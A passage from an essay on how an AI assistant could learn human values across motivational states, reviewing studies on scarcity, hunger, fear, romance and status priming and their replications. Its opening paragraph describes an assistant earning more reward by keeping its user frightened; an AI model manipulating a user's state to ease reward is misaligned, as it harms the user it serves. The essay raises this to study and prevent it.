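Such an assistant gets more reward by steering its user into contexts where reward is easy to get. A motivational mode could be such a context. If the assistant can get a reward of 8 in a week when the woman is frightened and only 5 when she is calm, then over 50 weeks it gets 150 more by keeping her frightened, even if it serves each mode perfectly. One remedy is for the assistant to compare outcomes only when they involve the same sequence of contexts, so that it has no preference about which mode she is in. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues say it is still unclear how to build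 this at scale.

They regard informed preferences, which are close to Yudkowsky's volitions, as only a partial solution. Values also drift, adapt to oppressive or addictive surroundings, or change because people choose a new way of life. In such cases the later preferences may be no better informed than the earlier ones, so more information doesn't show which to follow.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues would align an assistant with the standards of a good assistant. It wouldn't assume it knew what a person wanted, and it would help her understand hard choices but leave them to her. It would look for the values behind her requests, and if she wanted to hurt someone out of anger, it might try to talk her out of it. This partly gives up the view that her own reflection should decide, because they think society has to agree on what a good assistant does.

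If values explain preferences, a machine can also reason from one value to another. De Font-Reaulx (2025), in *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values*, points out that he has never met Emmanuel Macron's cousin but can be confident that the cousin doesn't want a scorpion in his bedroom. The cousin presumably values his health, and a scorpion threatens it. Similarly, someone who wants to avoid flu and believes that vaccines prevent it will probably value being vaccinated.

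De Font-Reaulx calculates the value of an outcome o as its value for its own sake, r(o), plus its impact on other outcomes that the person cares about. If x either happens or doesn't, his formula for the impact of o on x simplifies to

Impact = [V(x) − V(not x)] × [P(x if o) − P(x if not o)]

Suppose keeping her home is worth 100 more to the woman than losing it, her rent is 80 and she has no savings. The gig gives her a 0.4 chance of keeping her home and the shift gives her none, so the gig's impact is 100 × 0.4 = 40. With the loan of 30, the shift is certain to let her keep her home, so the gig's impact becomes 100 × (0.4 − 1) = −60. She therefore goes back to the shift, as she did when her reward function included the rent.

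The calculation uses her beliefs, which may be wrong. De Font-Reaulx describes a person who smokes only because he thinks it hardly affects his health, and leaves open whether an AI should serve what he wants now or what he would want if he understood the health effects. Frankfurt's and Yudkowsky's approaches can lead to different answers, since the smoker may sincerely endorse his smoking.

### Asking what matters, and when

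Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman (2024) tried collecting values from people directly. Their paper, *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?*, defines values as criteria that people use in choosing and that matter to them beyond the choice itself. Someone picking a restaurant for a reunion with a close friend might want it to be open and to be quiet enough for an intimate talk, but only the second criterion reflects something she cherishes.

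The researchers asked 500 people, representative of the United States by age, sex and politics, how a chatbot should respond to one of three contentious requests, such as a Christian girl's question about whether to have an abortion. A program running on GPT-4 then interviewed each person. If someone answered with a slogan, the program asked what good thing the slogan protected, what the person had paid attention to in similar choices, or what someone they admired would pay attention to. It turned the answers into a "values card", a short list of things to pay attention to, which the person could edit.

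Each value applies in a context, such as advising someone in distress. To find out which values people considered wiser in a context, Klingefjord and colleagues showed them stories about a fictional person who moved from one value to another, and asked whether that person had become wiser. The new value was supposed to clarify what mattered about the old one, or to balance it against something else. They produced a network of 85 values and 100 links, and a majority had supported each link.

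The process took a median of 15 minutes, and 97 percent of participants arrived at a card. About 89 percent felt well represented. People whose first answers sounded ideological were as likely as others to say that the result expressed what they cared about, which suggests that many of them had an underlying value they endorsed more than the slogan. On the abortion question, a value from someone who had faced that decision rose toward the top as more people took part, although the system had no instructions about whose experience to favor.

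The agreement about wisdom is weaker evidence. GPT-4 wrote the stories and was told to make each change look like a plausible gain in wisdom, so people may have been agreeing with a persuasive story. The study also didn't vary anyone's mode. An interviewer could ask the woman what she wants to attend to in two contexts, "when the rent is due and I have no savings" and "when I have savings". Her answers would still depend on which state she was in when she gave them.

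### A fearful choice, judged twice

Suppose the woman finishes a late shift and starts to walk home, which costs nothing. She hears footsteps behind her, gets scared and pays 20 for a taxi. The assistant that books her transport asks what she thinks of her choice to take the taxi, once during the ride while she is still afraid and again at breakfast. Her two answers can combine in four ways.

| | Calm self approves | Calm self rejects |
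|---|---|---|
| Frightened self approves | Count the choice as a value and offer taxis on such nights | Allow the taxi, infer no lasting want, and look for the source of the disagreement |
| Frightened self rejects | Count it as a value for now, and find out what she objected to | Count it as an error, and help her change in ways she accepts |

If both approve, the assistant can conclude that feeling safe on a night like this is worth at least 20 to her. It should record the footsteps along with the choice, because otherwise it may infer that she simply likes taxis.

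When she approves of the taxi while riding in it but calls it a waste at breakfast, the assistant should check the facts before accepting the breakfast answer. If the street is safe, and knowing this makes her stop approving of the taxi even while she is afraid, her fear was based on a false belief. If she still gives different answers once she knows the facts, the disagreement is about how much a small risk should matter, and at breakfast she may be underestimating how bad the fear was. An unnecessary taxi ride is much less harmful than an attack, so the assistant should book one when she asks, but it shouldn't buy her a monthly pass. It could also suggest something she might approve of in both states, such as a better-lit route.

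She might instead feel like a coward in the taxi but be glad the next day that she took it. Perhaps her coworkers saw her get in, and her objection came from a status mode. The assistant can treat the choice as a value for now and ask again after a night when nobody was watching.

If she rejects the choice both times, she resembles Frankfurt's unwilling addict, and the assistant shouldn't infer that she values the ride at 20. It could offer to call a friend who would walk with her, or help her find treatment if the fear keeps spreading. It should still book the taxi if she insists, because disapproving of her own fear doesn't give a machine permission to overrule her.

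### Whether reflection deserves the last word

Watson doubts that second-order desires have any special authority, since they are just more desires. A person could be as careless about them as the wanton is about his first-order desires. Adding a third order to check the second only moves the problem up a level. Frankfurt had said that a person can stop the series by committing herself decisively to one desire. According to Peeters in *Frankfurt on Identification and Satisfaction*, Watson called this arbitrary, and Frankfurt later admitted that his notion of commitment was obscure. Watson would rather start from a person's judgment and practical reason.

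A value learner doesn't need a final authority if one judgment can still improve on another. Klingefjord and colleagues, for example, ask whether one value corrects an omission in another, without tracing either to an ultimate principle. This approach doesn't resolve Watson's further worry about where endorsements come from. The citizens of *Brave New World*, conditioned from birth, might sincerely approve of everything they want. A machine could likewise change what its user endorses and then report that she approves.

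People are also in some motivational mode when they reflect, and calm people misjudge what they will want when they are hungry or in pain. The assistant could ask in several modes, but it mustn't then pool the answers. Suppose the woman approves of the taxi in nine out of ten answers when she is frightened and three out of ten when she is calm. If the assistant asks her 50 times in each state, she approves 60 percent of the time. If it asks 90 times at breakfast, when she is calm, and 10 times at night, when she is frightened, she approves 36 percent of the time. The pooled result changes from approval to disapproval even though her approval rate in each state stays the same, which is also what went wrong with the pooled record of her jobs.

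The order in which she considers cases can also matter, as Sotala grants, because an intuition that loses one argument may be weaker in the next. Suppose her thrift has a strength of 6, her caution 5 and her loyalty 4. The stronger intuition always wins, and the loser drops by 2. She has to decide whether to save the taxi fare by walking home, and whether to go out at night when a friend needs her. If she starts with the fare, thrift beats caution, which falls to 3, and loyalty then beats caution, so she goes out to her friend. If she starts with the friend, caution beats loyalty and she stays in, though thrift still beats caution when she considers the fare.

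Sotala sees an opportunity here, since a machine could guide people toward values that are easier to satisfy or reconcile with other people's. He would allow this only where a person's existing values approve of being guided, and some people would prefer to work out their values themselves. Even with that limit, whoever chooses the order has some power over the result. A machine could reduce that power by trying many orders and relying only on the conclusions that don't change. In this example, it would learn that she prefers to save the fare, but it would let her decide the question about her friend.

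People may also endorse whatever makes them look good, to others or to themselves. Lecture notes from MIT describe someone who wishes he wanted to give all his money to charity, because that desire would show him to be an excellent person, but who would be appalled if he gave it away. The machine should use Frankfurt's distinction and ask which desire he wants to act on, as well as which he would like to have. Klingefjord and colleagues' questions about past choices may help too, because people who have never lived by a value will find it harder to describe what they pay attention to when living by it. They claim only that the questions guard against well-meaning people repeating slogans, and a determined liar could still invent a history.

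Yudkowsky advises that an AI shouldn't guess about the disagreements that remain. When spread and muddle are high, it should leave the problem open and ask. It should also need much stronger evidence to push someone toward a particular future than to warn her away from one. If the woman wants to sign a six-month contract for steady shifts when she is calm but objects when she is frightened, the assistant could ask the employer for a one-month trial and ask her again after the next rent notice.

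## Do scarcity and hunger change aims or impair choice?

An assistant would need to ask the woman fewer questions if it knew how being short of money usually affects people. The rival views of her choices predict different effects.

If scarcity impairs choice, people should reason worse when they are short of money and regret more of their choices. *On the psychology of poverty* (Haushofer and Fehr, 2014) presents a version of this view, in which poverty causes stress and low mood, which may lead to short-sighted and overcautious decisions. If scarcity changes only a person's circumstances, her choices should be as consistent as anyone else's, given what she owns and owes. If it changes her aims, she should choose differently from someone who has the same money and bills but doesn't feel short of money.

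A single choice can fit all of these explanations. Suppose the woman can have 100 today or 110 in a month, and she takes the 100. She may have failed to think ahead, or she may care less about next month than she usually does. Or her rent may be due today and borrowing 100 for the month would cost her 15, so waiting for the 110 would leave her 5 worse off.

### Shoppers and sugarcane farmers

The best-known evidence for impairment comes from Mani, Mullainathan and colleagues (2013), in *Poverty Impedes Cognitive Function*. They asked 101 shoppers at a New Jersey mall to imagine money problems, such as a car repair costing $150 for some shoppers and $1,500 for others. While considering what to do, the shoppers solved pattern-completion puzzles common in IQ tests and did a task in which they often had to hold back their first response. When the repair cost $150, shoppers above and below the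 median income did about equally well. Poorer shoppers did much worse on both tasks when it cost $1,500, while richer shoppers did equally well at either price.

Two repeats of the experiment, with 100 and 96 shoppers, gave similar results. The effects ranged from 0.88 to 0.94 standard deviations, which Mani and colleagues equate to about 13 IQ points. Poorer shoppers still did worse when they earned 25 cents for each right answer, and when they finished the money problem before starting the tasks. When the problems used the same numbers but weren't about money, the larger numbers didn't put poorer shoppers at a disadvantage.

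Mani and colleagues studied a real shortage by testing 464 sugarcane farmers in Tamil Nadu, India, before and after the harvest that brings in most of their income. In the two weeks before the first test, 78 percent had pawned something, compared with 4 percent before the second. The farmers solved an average of 4.35 out of ten puzzles before the harvest and 5.45 after it. They also did a counting task, in which the correct answer to "5 5 5" is "three". It took them an average of 146 seconds before the harvest and 131 after.

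People often do better the second time they take a test, so Mani and colleagues tested another 100 farmers only after the harvest. These farmers did about as well on the puzzles as those taking the tests a second time, and counted about as fast, although practice may explain some of the fall in counting errors. Hard physical work is an unlikely explanation, because the results were similar for 316 farmers who had finished harvesting but were still waiting for payment. Hunger is also unlikely, because farmers in a pilot study spent no less on food before the harvest than after it.

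These tests all measure reasoning, and a farmer who solves fewer puzzles may still know which bill to pay first. Mani and colleagues cite earlier evidence that farmers make better investments in fertilizer when they decide right after the harvest. But farmers also have more cash then, which could explain the better investments just as well as better reasoning could.

### American households around payday

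Carvalho, Meier and Wang (2016), in *Poverty and Economic Decision-Making*, tested choices as well as reasoning. They ran two online studies with 3,821 Americans with household incomes of $40,000 a year or less, and randomly assigned them to take a survey shortly before or after payday. In the larger study, the before-payday group's median bank balance and median spending over the past week were both a third lower than the after-payday group's.

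People before payday reasoned no worse than people after payday. On the counting task from the Indian study, the two groups' speeds differed by 0.004 standard deviations, although the study was large enough to detect a difference of 0.11. By the same measure, the farmers' speeds before and after the harvest differed by 1.12. The payday groups also took similar risks, and their choices between gambles were equally consistent, averaging 0.85 in both groups on an index where 1 means that a person's choices never contradict one another. People before payday did report worrying more about money.

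The groups did differ in choices about money and time. Each person divided $500 between an earlier check and a later one that included interest. When the earlier check could go out that day instead of in four weeks, people before payday shifted $10.60 more toward it than people after payday did.

To test whether this was a loss of self-control, Carvalho and colleagues also offered a choice between a shorter survey soon and a longer one a month later. Both groups were more inclined to put off the work when the earlier deadline was close, but people before payday were no more prone to this than people after it. Carvalho and colleagues conclude that people before payday wanted money sooner because they had trouble getting cash, and that their self-control hadn't changed. The preference for immediate money was clear only among people without a credit card, as this explanation predicts, but the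 difference between people with and without a card was not statistically significant.

A machine given only the choices about money would infer that people care less about the future just before payday, and so would wrongly predict that they put off more work.

Payday is a much milder test than a harvest, because it comes every few weeks on a known date. Carvalho and colleagues tried to allow for this by comparing how much spending fell. In the Indian pilot study, farmers spent 30 percent less on nonfood items before the harvest than after it. In the two American studies, total spending was 23 and 48 percent lower before payday. By this measure, the farmers' shortage was not severe enough to explain why their scores differed so much more than the Americans' did. But spending may understate the farmers' difficulties, since 99 percent of them had loans before the harvest and may have borrowed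 to keep their spending up.

### Zambian farmers in the hungry season

People tend to keep what they have, even if they were just given it at random. In *Poor and Rational*, Fehr, Fink and Jack (2020) used this tendency to measure mistakes. They gave farmers from 3,059 households in Zambia one of two items of similar value, such as washing powder or salt, and later offered to swap it for the other.

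If equal numbers of farmers got powder and salt, about half should accept a swap, whatever share of them prefers each item. Suppose 60 percent prefer the powder. Then 40 percent of those who got powder and 60 percent of those who got salt have the item they like less, which averages to half of all the farmers. Only 35 percent accepted.

The farmers made this mistake less often when they had fewer resources. In the hungry season before the harvest, more than 60 percent of households reported food shortages, compared with fewer than 10 percent around harvest time. Farmers were 9 to 12 percentage points more likely to swap in the hungry season than after the 2014 harvest, when about 30 percent swapped. Farmers in some randomly chosen villages could borrow about $35 in cash or maize during the hungry season. Those who had received this loan two or three weeks earlier were 18 percentage points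 less likely to swap than those without it. That estimate is imprecise, and the effect faded within weeks.

The farmers' tastes hardly changed. When Fehr and colleagues let some of them choose between powder and salt, 65 percent took powder in the hungry season, and 60 and 57 percent took it after the two harvests, differences that chance could easily produce. The farmers did no worse on reasoning tests in the hungry season, and did better on some simple tests of attention. Fehr and colleagues conclude in the version published in 2022 that changes in cognitive performance don't explain the effect.

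They think people pay more attention when a mistake would cost them more. This fits another of their tests, in which farmers chose between a solar lamp and its value in cash, about $14. Farmers swapped about 10 percentage points more often than they did with the cheap items, even though this test took place after a harvest.

In this case, choices made in times of plenty are less informative than choices made under scarcity, because they depend more on which item people happened to be given. A designer who distrusted the choices made under scarcity would be discounting the more informative ones. But swapping salt for washing powder is a simple decision with an immediate benefit, so it doesn't follow that a shortage of money would help anyone choose a loan.

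### What a beer is worth

Shah, Shafir and Mullainathan (2015), in *Scarcity Frames Value*, found a similar pattern in the United States. They asked people to imagine lying on a hot beach while a friend offers to fetch a beer from either a fancy hotel or a run-down grocery store, and to name the most they would pay for it. The seller shouldn't matter, because they would be drinking the same beer on the same beach either way.

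In a sample of 149, people with higher incomes offered $6.09 for a beer from a hotel and $4.21 for one from a grocery. People with lower incomes offered $4.44 for the hotel's beer and $5.37 for the grocery's, a difference that was not statistically significant. Shah and colleagues think that people who are short of money compare the beer with other things they need, which cost the same whoever sells the beer. In a separate survey about the same scene, people with lower incomes were more likely to say they would think about what else the money could buy.

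The effect was much smaller in a representative sample of 1,898 people. Those with higher incomes offered $1.34 more for the hotel's beer, and those with lower incomes offered 50 cents more. Low income also didn't protect people from every irrelevant influence. When Shah and colleagues first showed people an arbitrary number, it had about the same effect on how much they would pay, whatever their income.

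People with low incomes differ from others in many ways besides being short of money. To isolate scarcity, Shah and colleagues gave 73 people either 75 or 250 seconds for a quiz game and asked how big a loss ten seconds would feel. People with 250 seconds rated the loss as bigger after thinking about their time for one round than for the whole game. Among people with 75 seconds, the ratings did not clearly differ.

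This experiment has a weaker replication record than the comparisons by income. *Scarcity Frames Value*, an entry in FORRT's register of replications, lists a failed test of this design with about 200 people (p = .19) and a successful replication from a collection of student projects. *Scarcity improves economic valuations when cognitively salient* (Isler, Yilmaz and Dulleck, 2023) tested the comparisons by income in a preregistered study of 3,442 people during the pandemic. The seller of the beer again tended to matter less to people with low incomes, particularly if they were thinking about scarcity.

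### The wider replication record

The failed test of the quiz game was part of an audit in which O'Donnell, Dev, Antonoplis and colleagues repeated 20 studies on the psychology of scarcity (*Empirical audit and review and an assessment of evidentiary value*, 2021). PhD students chose the subject and picked the studies at random from those that cited an influential paper by Shah, Mullainathan and Shafir, according to The Last Word on Nothing's *An Empirical Audit*.

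Some of the 20 results replicated well and others clearly failed to. O'Donnell and colleagues chose not to give an overall success rate because the field is so varied. FORRT's *On the Psychology of Scarcity* reports one replication in which reminders of scarcity made no overall difference to generosity (p = .90). In *Replicating scarcity*, Collins was surprised that a link between economic insecurity and physical pain replicated. He thinks it is time to stop repeating the claim that a hypothetical car repair lowers a poor person's IQ by 13 or 14 points.

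Two letters criticized the audit. *A scarcity literature mischaracterized with an empirical audit* (2023) objected to how it described the field, and Lynch, Fernbach and Kan (2023), in *Auditing the value of empirical audits*, stressed the practices that replications must follow to be reliable. The audit's sample is also of limited use for judging whether scarcity impairs choice, because a study of pain or materialism may cite the original paper without testing any of its claims about decisions.

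Shah, Mullainathan and Shafir (2019) tested their findings more directly in *An exercise in self-replication*, repeating all the experiments from their 2012 paper with large samples. Scarcity again made people focus more on the task at hand and borrow too much. But they, like another team before them, failed to reproduce the finding that scarcity tired people out for later tasks.

The borrowing result is some of the best evidence that scarcity impairs choice. The experimenters know what players in a game are trying to win, so they can tell when borrowing leaves a player worse off by her own standard. Fehr and colleagues cite a field experiment in which Kaur and colleagues varied when casual workers in India received their wages. Workers who got half their pay midway produced more than those who were paid only at the end, perhaps because they could pay more attention to the job.

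### Hunger and patience

In a 2019 experiment by Jordan Skrynka and Benjamin Vincent, people chose between smaller rewards soon and larger ones later, once when they had eaten and once when they were hungry. Hunger made them much less patient about food. It also made them less patient about money and music downloads, but the effect was about a quarter as large.

Circumstances can explain the impatience for food, because a snack does more for someone who is hungry now. Music doesn't relieve hunger, so the impatience for music must come either from a broader change in how much people care about the future or from hunger interfering with a decision that has nothing to do with food. The impatience for money also counts against Loewenstein's view that hunger makes people impatient mainly for food.

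The snack experiment in Amsterdam is better evidence of error, because present hunger influenced orders for the following week.

Hunger over a whole season may affect people differently from a missed meal. The Zambian farmers did no worse on reasoning tests in the season when food was scarcest.

### Which view fits which choice

No one view explains all of these results.

| Choice | Effect of scarcity or hunger | View that fits best |
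|---|---|---|
| Money now or later | People want it sooner | Changed circumstances |
| Work now or later | No clear change around payday | Changed circumstances |
| Swapping household goods | Fewer mistakes | Changed circumstances, with more attention |
| Borrowing in a game | People borrow too much | Impaired choice |
| Snacks for next week | Present hunger affects the order | Impaired choice |
| Music now or later | Hungry people are slightly less patient | Changed aims or impaired choice |

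For ordinary decisions about money, an assistant should therefore look first at the person's savings, bills and access to credit. It has more reason to suspect a mistake when someone borrows under pressure, or when a hungry person makes plans for a time when they won't be hungry.

The evidence on gambling is less clear. Carvalho and colleagues found no average change in risk taking before payday, but some people may have become bolder while others became more cautious, as the desperation threshold predicts. Perhaps few participants were as close to losing their homes as the woman is.

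The evidence is weakest for the idea that people's aims change, partly because most of these studies couldn't detect such a change. A harvest or a payday changes how much money people have and how short of money they feel at the same time, and none of the studies asked people whether they regretted their choices.

A better experiment would vary people's need for money separately from how much they are thinking about it. Researchers could recruit people whose rent is due the next day, have everyone look through their bills and bank balances so that they all start with the same information, and then lend half of them the rent. Half of each group would next spend five minutes planning how to pay their bills, while the rest planned something neutral, such as a bus journey. Immediately afterwards, everyone would choose between a sure payment and a gamble, both for real money.

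The participants would also make one choice in which an option pays less whatever happens, so that anyone who picks it has made a mistake. A day later, they could reverse their decision about the gamble at no cost. They would have to do this before learning the result, because people who lose may regret even a sensible gamble. Half would decide after planning their bills again, and half when they were calm. The views predict different results:

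- If scarcity changes only circumstances, the loan will affect who gambles, but planning the bills won't.
- If it impairs choice, planning the bills will lead more people to pick the option that always pays less, and more of them will reverse their decision about the gamble, whichever state they are in when they reconsider.
- If it changes aims, planning the bills will affect who gambles without causing more mistakes. People will tend to reverse their decision when they are calm and keep it when they feel short again.

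The researchers would need about 390 people in each group to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a rise from 40 to 50 percent in the share who gamble. That is more than five times the total number who played the quiz game. They would also need to check that planning the bills made people feel short of money, because if it didn't, the lack of an effect would not be evidence about scarcity.

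## How far do threat, status and group conflict change choices?

Threat, romance and status are easier to separate from a person's circumstances than scarcity is. A psychologist can frighten people with a story without changing their savings, rent or safety. If their choices then change, a change in their circumstances can't be the reason.

Tracking modes makes a value learner more complicated and gives it more ways to go wrong. Tracking them is worthwhile only if they change choices a lot and fairly consistently.

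### Stories meant to trigger a motive

In most priming experiments, the cue is a story or a set of pictures, and the choices that follow seem unrelated to it. In *Economic Decision Biases and Fundamental Motivations*, Li, Kenrick and colleagues (2012) told students that they were in a memory study and that the questions about money were there to give them time to forget the text.

The questions measured loss aversion, the tendency to weigh a loss more heavily than an equal gain. If a loss counts λ times as much as a gain, a coin flip that wins 150 or loses 100 is worth

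0.5 × 150 − 0.5 × λ × 100

If λ is 2, a commonly quoted figure, the flip is worth −25 and a person should refuse it. If λ is 1, meaning no loss aversion, the flip is worth 25 and she should accept it. A cue that removed loss aversion would therefore reverse the decision.

In the first experiment, 170 students read an 800-word story. Some imagined a romantic day with an attractive stranger that ended in a kiss, and others imagined looking for a household item. They then said how much they would pay to move up in areas of life such as popularity and safety, and how much to avoid moving down by the same amount. The romantic story made men less loss averse (p = .011), enough that they would pay slightly more for a gain than to avoid an equal loss. It had no significant effect on women. In a second experiment, 113 students said how happy or unhappy they would be to gain or lose various sums of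 money, and the pattern was the same.

The third experiment added a threatening story. Some of the 211 students imagined being alone in a house at night and hearing noises, until an intruder was about to enter the bedroom. This story made both sexes more loss averse (p = .020), while the romantic one again made men less so (p = .047). Both stories were exciting but moved men's loss aversion in opposite directions, so excitement alone couldn't explain the results. But the experiment had only 77 men across six conditions, about 13 in each.

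Stories that triggered a status motive also seemed to change choices. Griskevicius, Tybur and Van den Bergh reported in *Going Green to Be Seen* (2010) that these stories made people more likely to choose environmentally friendly products, which often cost more and work less well than ordinary ones. They interpreted these choices as a way to gain a reputation for altruism.

Griskevicius and colleagues gave American students a fake New York Times article about rising violence. *The influence of mortality and socioeconomic status on risk and delayed rewards* (Pepper, Corby and colleagues, 2017) explains that the article had no overall effect on the students' choices. After reading it, students who had grown up wealthier took fewer risks and became more patient, while those who had grown up poorer took more risks and became less patient. If this pattern were right, a machine learning a person's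 values would need to know about her childhood as well as her present motivational mode.

### Romance in larger samples

Shanks, Vadillo and colleagues (2015), in *Romance, Risk, and Replication*, ran eight studies of romantic priming with more than 1,600 participants. None of them reproduced the original effects.

One of the eight tested the loss aversion result with 650 people. Shanks and colleagues registered their plan in advance, which limited their freedom to choose a favorable analysis afterward. The 222 people who got the romantic cue were no less loss averse than the 222 in the control group. In *Still No Evidence that Risk-Taking and Consumer Choices can be Primed*, Shanks and Vadillo (2019) report that this held for both men and women and at every age. Participants as a whole were loss averse, so the measure worked.

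Shanks and colleagues also collected 43 effects from 15 published articles. Small studies are less precise than large ones, so their results should scatter widely on both sides of the true effect. Here, the smaller studies reported larger effects, and few weak or negative results balanced them. This suggests that researchers did not publish failed studies, or tried several analyses until one produced an effect. Replication Index's *Replicability Report No.2* (2016) describes cues ranging from images shown too briefly to notice to several minutes of imagining a romantic scene.

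Kenrick and three colleagues, led by Jill Sundie, defended romantic priming in a 2018 comment, arguing that such effects depend on context. Many of the original participants were young heterosexual students, whereas the replications included people of other orientations and people as old as 60. Shanks and Vadillo answered that only 12 of the 235 people in one pair of replications identified as homosexual, and that excluding either them or the participants over 35 did not change the results.

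The defenders also pooled all 144 effects in the 15 articles, including many that the original researchers had expected to be zero. They thought the results varied too much to belong in a single average. Shanks and Vadillo replied with a simulation in which the cue had no effect. In each run, they simulated 1,000 studies, kept only the significant positive results (about 25), and mixed them with 100 unselected results. Every time, the mixture seemed to contain real differences between studies.

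When Shanks and Vadillo corrected the 144 effects for selective publication, the average fell from 0.24 standard deviations to 0.12, with a confidence interval of 0.04 to 0.19. They don't think such a mixed collection has a meaningful average, but the corrected figure is still above zero, so these results don't prove that romantic cues have no effect.

The defenders' best evidence was an analysis of the published p-values that they thought showed a real effect. But the same analysis implied that a typical study had only a 37 percent chance of detecting its effect. The chance that ten such studies would all detect their effects is about 1 in 20,000, yet nearly all the published studies reported finding theirs.

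The cue in the replications made people want a romantic partner more, by 0.41 standard deviations, although the defenders suggested it may have been too weak. So people can feel the motive that a cue is meant to trigger without choosing differently, which is a problem for a theory in which attention, motivation and choice all change together.

Positive results continue to appear. Shanks and Vadillo acknowledge one successful preregistered study, in which pictures of the opposite sex affected men's self-control, generosity and honesty. Heng Li (2025), in *Blind Love, Risky Romance*, reports four experiments in which romantic cues increased risk taking. PsyPost's *New psychology research finds romantic cues reduce self-control and increase risky behavior* describes one in which people who had read a romantic story clicked more often on a link about how to become a briber than people who had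 read about a friendship. Those who read the romantic story also reported less self-control, which would favor the view that modes cause mistakes. Dolan (2025), in *Men exhibit stronger sunk cost bias than women*, describes another experiment, which found that romantic cues made men more prone than women to persist with a bad investment. These findings need independent replication, because the earlier literature also consisted almost entirely of successes.

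### Status, danger and death

The status story did no better than the romantic one. In *Collaborative registered replication of Griskevicius et al. 2010*, 24 groups of students in six countries repeated the first experiment on green products with 3,774 people. They found no evidence that the story affected what people chose.

Pepper and colleagues tried three times to reproduce the effect of the article about violence, first with 72 British students, then with 159 and 162 people online. They rewrote the article for British readers, replacing shootings with stabbings. Participants chose between a 50 percent chance of £800 and various guaranteed amounts, and between £100 tomorrow and a larger sum in 90 days. Childhood wealth didn't alter the article's effect in any of the three experiments or in the combined data. The tests weren't identical to the original, because the British article made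 the world seem about as dangerous but less uncertain. PsyPost reports that Joe Gladstone, Meredith Lehman and Mallory Decker ran a preregistered replication and also concluded that their results challenged the original finding.

Death is a more direct threat than crime. Kelley and Schmeichel found in *Thinking about Death Reduces Delay Discounting* that people who wrote about their own death became more willing to wait for a larger reward. They acknowledged that the opposite prediction was also plausible, since some earlier studies had found that thoughts of death weaken self-control. Tunney and Raybould (2022) repeated the experiment with 189 people in *Thinking about neither death nor poverty affects delay discounting*. Those who wrote about death were no more patient than those who wrote about dental surgery, and if anything slightly less so (p = .088).

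Tunney and Raybould also showed 238 people images of either recession or abundance. An earlier study had reported that recession images made people from poorer backgrounds less patient, but this experiment didn't reproduce that effect. Participants who were less well off as adults tended to want their money sooner, whichever images they saw. A third experiment reproduced an earlier finding that imagining future events affects patience. So short exercises can change how people weigh the future, and online testing can't fully explain the failures in the other two experiments.

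Some of the psychology behind these cues does replicate. In *Registered Replication Report Study 3 from Trafimow and Hughes 2012* (Rife, 2025), 22 laboratories in 11 countries tested 3,447 participants and found that reminders of death made death-related thoughts come to mind more easily, particularly when measured without a delay. According to terror management theory, such thoughts should also make people favor their own group and defend its worldview, so reminders of death would trigger coalition mode. In *Mortality salience effects fail to replicate in traditional and novel measures*, Sætrevik and Sjåstad did not find those further effects.

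### People who lived through violence

A story about an intruder is a poor substitute for a real war. Researchers can't randomly assign people to a war, but they can compare people whom the same war affected to different degrees. *Can War Foster Cooperation?* (Bauer, Blattman and colleagues, 2016) reanalyzed the data from 16 such studies of conflicts in Sierra Leone, Uganda, Burundi, Nepal, Israel and elsewhere. Overall, people more exposed to violence scored slightly higher on cooperation, by 0.08 standard deviations. The table shows the paper's estimates for particular kinds of behavior, from a model that lets the effect differ between wars.

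| Behavior | Effect of exposure (standard deviations) | p |
|---|---|---|
| Generosity and cooperation in experimental games | 0.18 | < .01 |
| Community leadership and participation | 0.17 | .07 |
| Membership of social groups | 0.12 | .10 |
| Interest in politics | 0.02 | .57 |
| Voting | −0.01 | .86 |
| Trust | −0.04 | .64 |

In games, exposure to war raised cooperation by about 0.25 standard deviations when people played with members of their own village, class or other group. An effect of that size would put about 60 percent of exposed people above the median for unexposed people. With outsiders the effect was 0.04, which chance could easily produce. Exposure made people no less generous to outsiders on average, but only four sets of results covered outsiders, compared with twelve for insiders.

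The pattern is clearest in Sierra Leone, which had a civil war from 1991 to 2002. In one large survey, 44 percent of people said that a member of their household had been killed. Eight years after the violence, victims were 23 percentage points less likely than others to choose selfishly when sharing with someone from their own village, but they were no more generous than others to people from a distant village. Young street soccer players who had seen more violence gave more to their teammates but not to their opponents, and got more yellow and red cards.

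In Tajikistan, neighbors had often fought each other. When researchers there anonymously paired people from the same village, those more exposed to violence trusted their partners less, especially where opposing sides lived close together. Yet they took part in more local groups than less exposed people did, and in those groups they could choose their company. A machine that learned a survivor's generosity from watching her with friends could therefore badly misjudge how she would treat strangers, or even some of her neighbors.

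These studies are observational. Fighters may have targeted leading families, who were already more active in village life, and the least cooperative people may have moved away. The studies adjust for such differences where they can, and different methods give similar results, but Bauer and colleagues say that no method removes the problem entirely.

War may also not be necessary for these effects. A study of crime victims in many countries found effects of about the same size, which makes it less certain that conflict between groups is the cause. One evolutionary explanation that Bauer and colleagues consider is that a history of competition between groups left humans with a tendency to support their own side when it is under threat. Another explanation, an economic one, is that people who have lost their property depend more on their neighbors for help, so they have more reason to stay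 on good terms with them. The games offer some evidence against the economic explanation, because in the simplest ones people divide money anonymously and only once, so the recipient can't return the favor. However, people may bring a habit of generosity into the laboratory from a village where being generous does benefit them.

The effect looks more like a lasting change than a temporary state. Most of the studies took place years after the violence, up to 13 years in Tajikistan, and the effect didn't fade with time. Bauer and colleagues describe only one clear example of a temporary change. During the 2006 war between Israel and Hezbollah, older Israelis became more willing to punish unfair offers and reward cooperation, then returned to normal. A coalition mode should produce this pattern, but the study had 50 participants and compared different dates, so something else that happened that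 summer might explain the change.

### The same benefits without the platinum

The best evidence on status comes from a real purchase. The economist Leonardo Bursztyn and colleagues worked with an Indonesian bank that sold platinum credit cards to high-income customers. The bank offered some customers the platinum card and others the same benefits without the platinum name. The platinum card was more popular, and customers were also more likely to use it in social settings, where other people could see it.

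Suppose the platinum card is worth 45 to a customer, 30 for its services and 15 for the rank it gives him. A machine that recorded the card's services but not its name would attribute all 45 to the services. It might then recommend a plain card with better services, worth 40 to him, and wrongly predict that he would accept it. Whether an assistant should help him gain rank is a separate question.

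The experiment shows that people want rank, but it doesn't establish that they enter a status mode, because the bank did nothing to trigger one. A customer might want the platinum card just as much in any week of the year. Bursztyn and colleagues did find some evidence that raising people's self-esteem lowers their demand for status goods, which suggests that this desire can vary with a person's state. Status is a well-supported motive, but the failed replication on green products suggests that reading a short story doesn't reliably strengthen it.

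### Switches, degrees and duration

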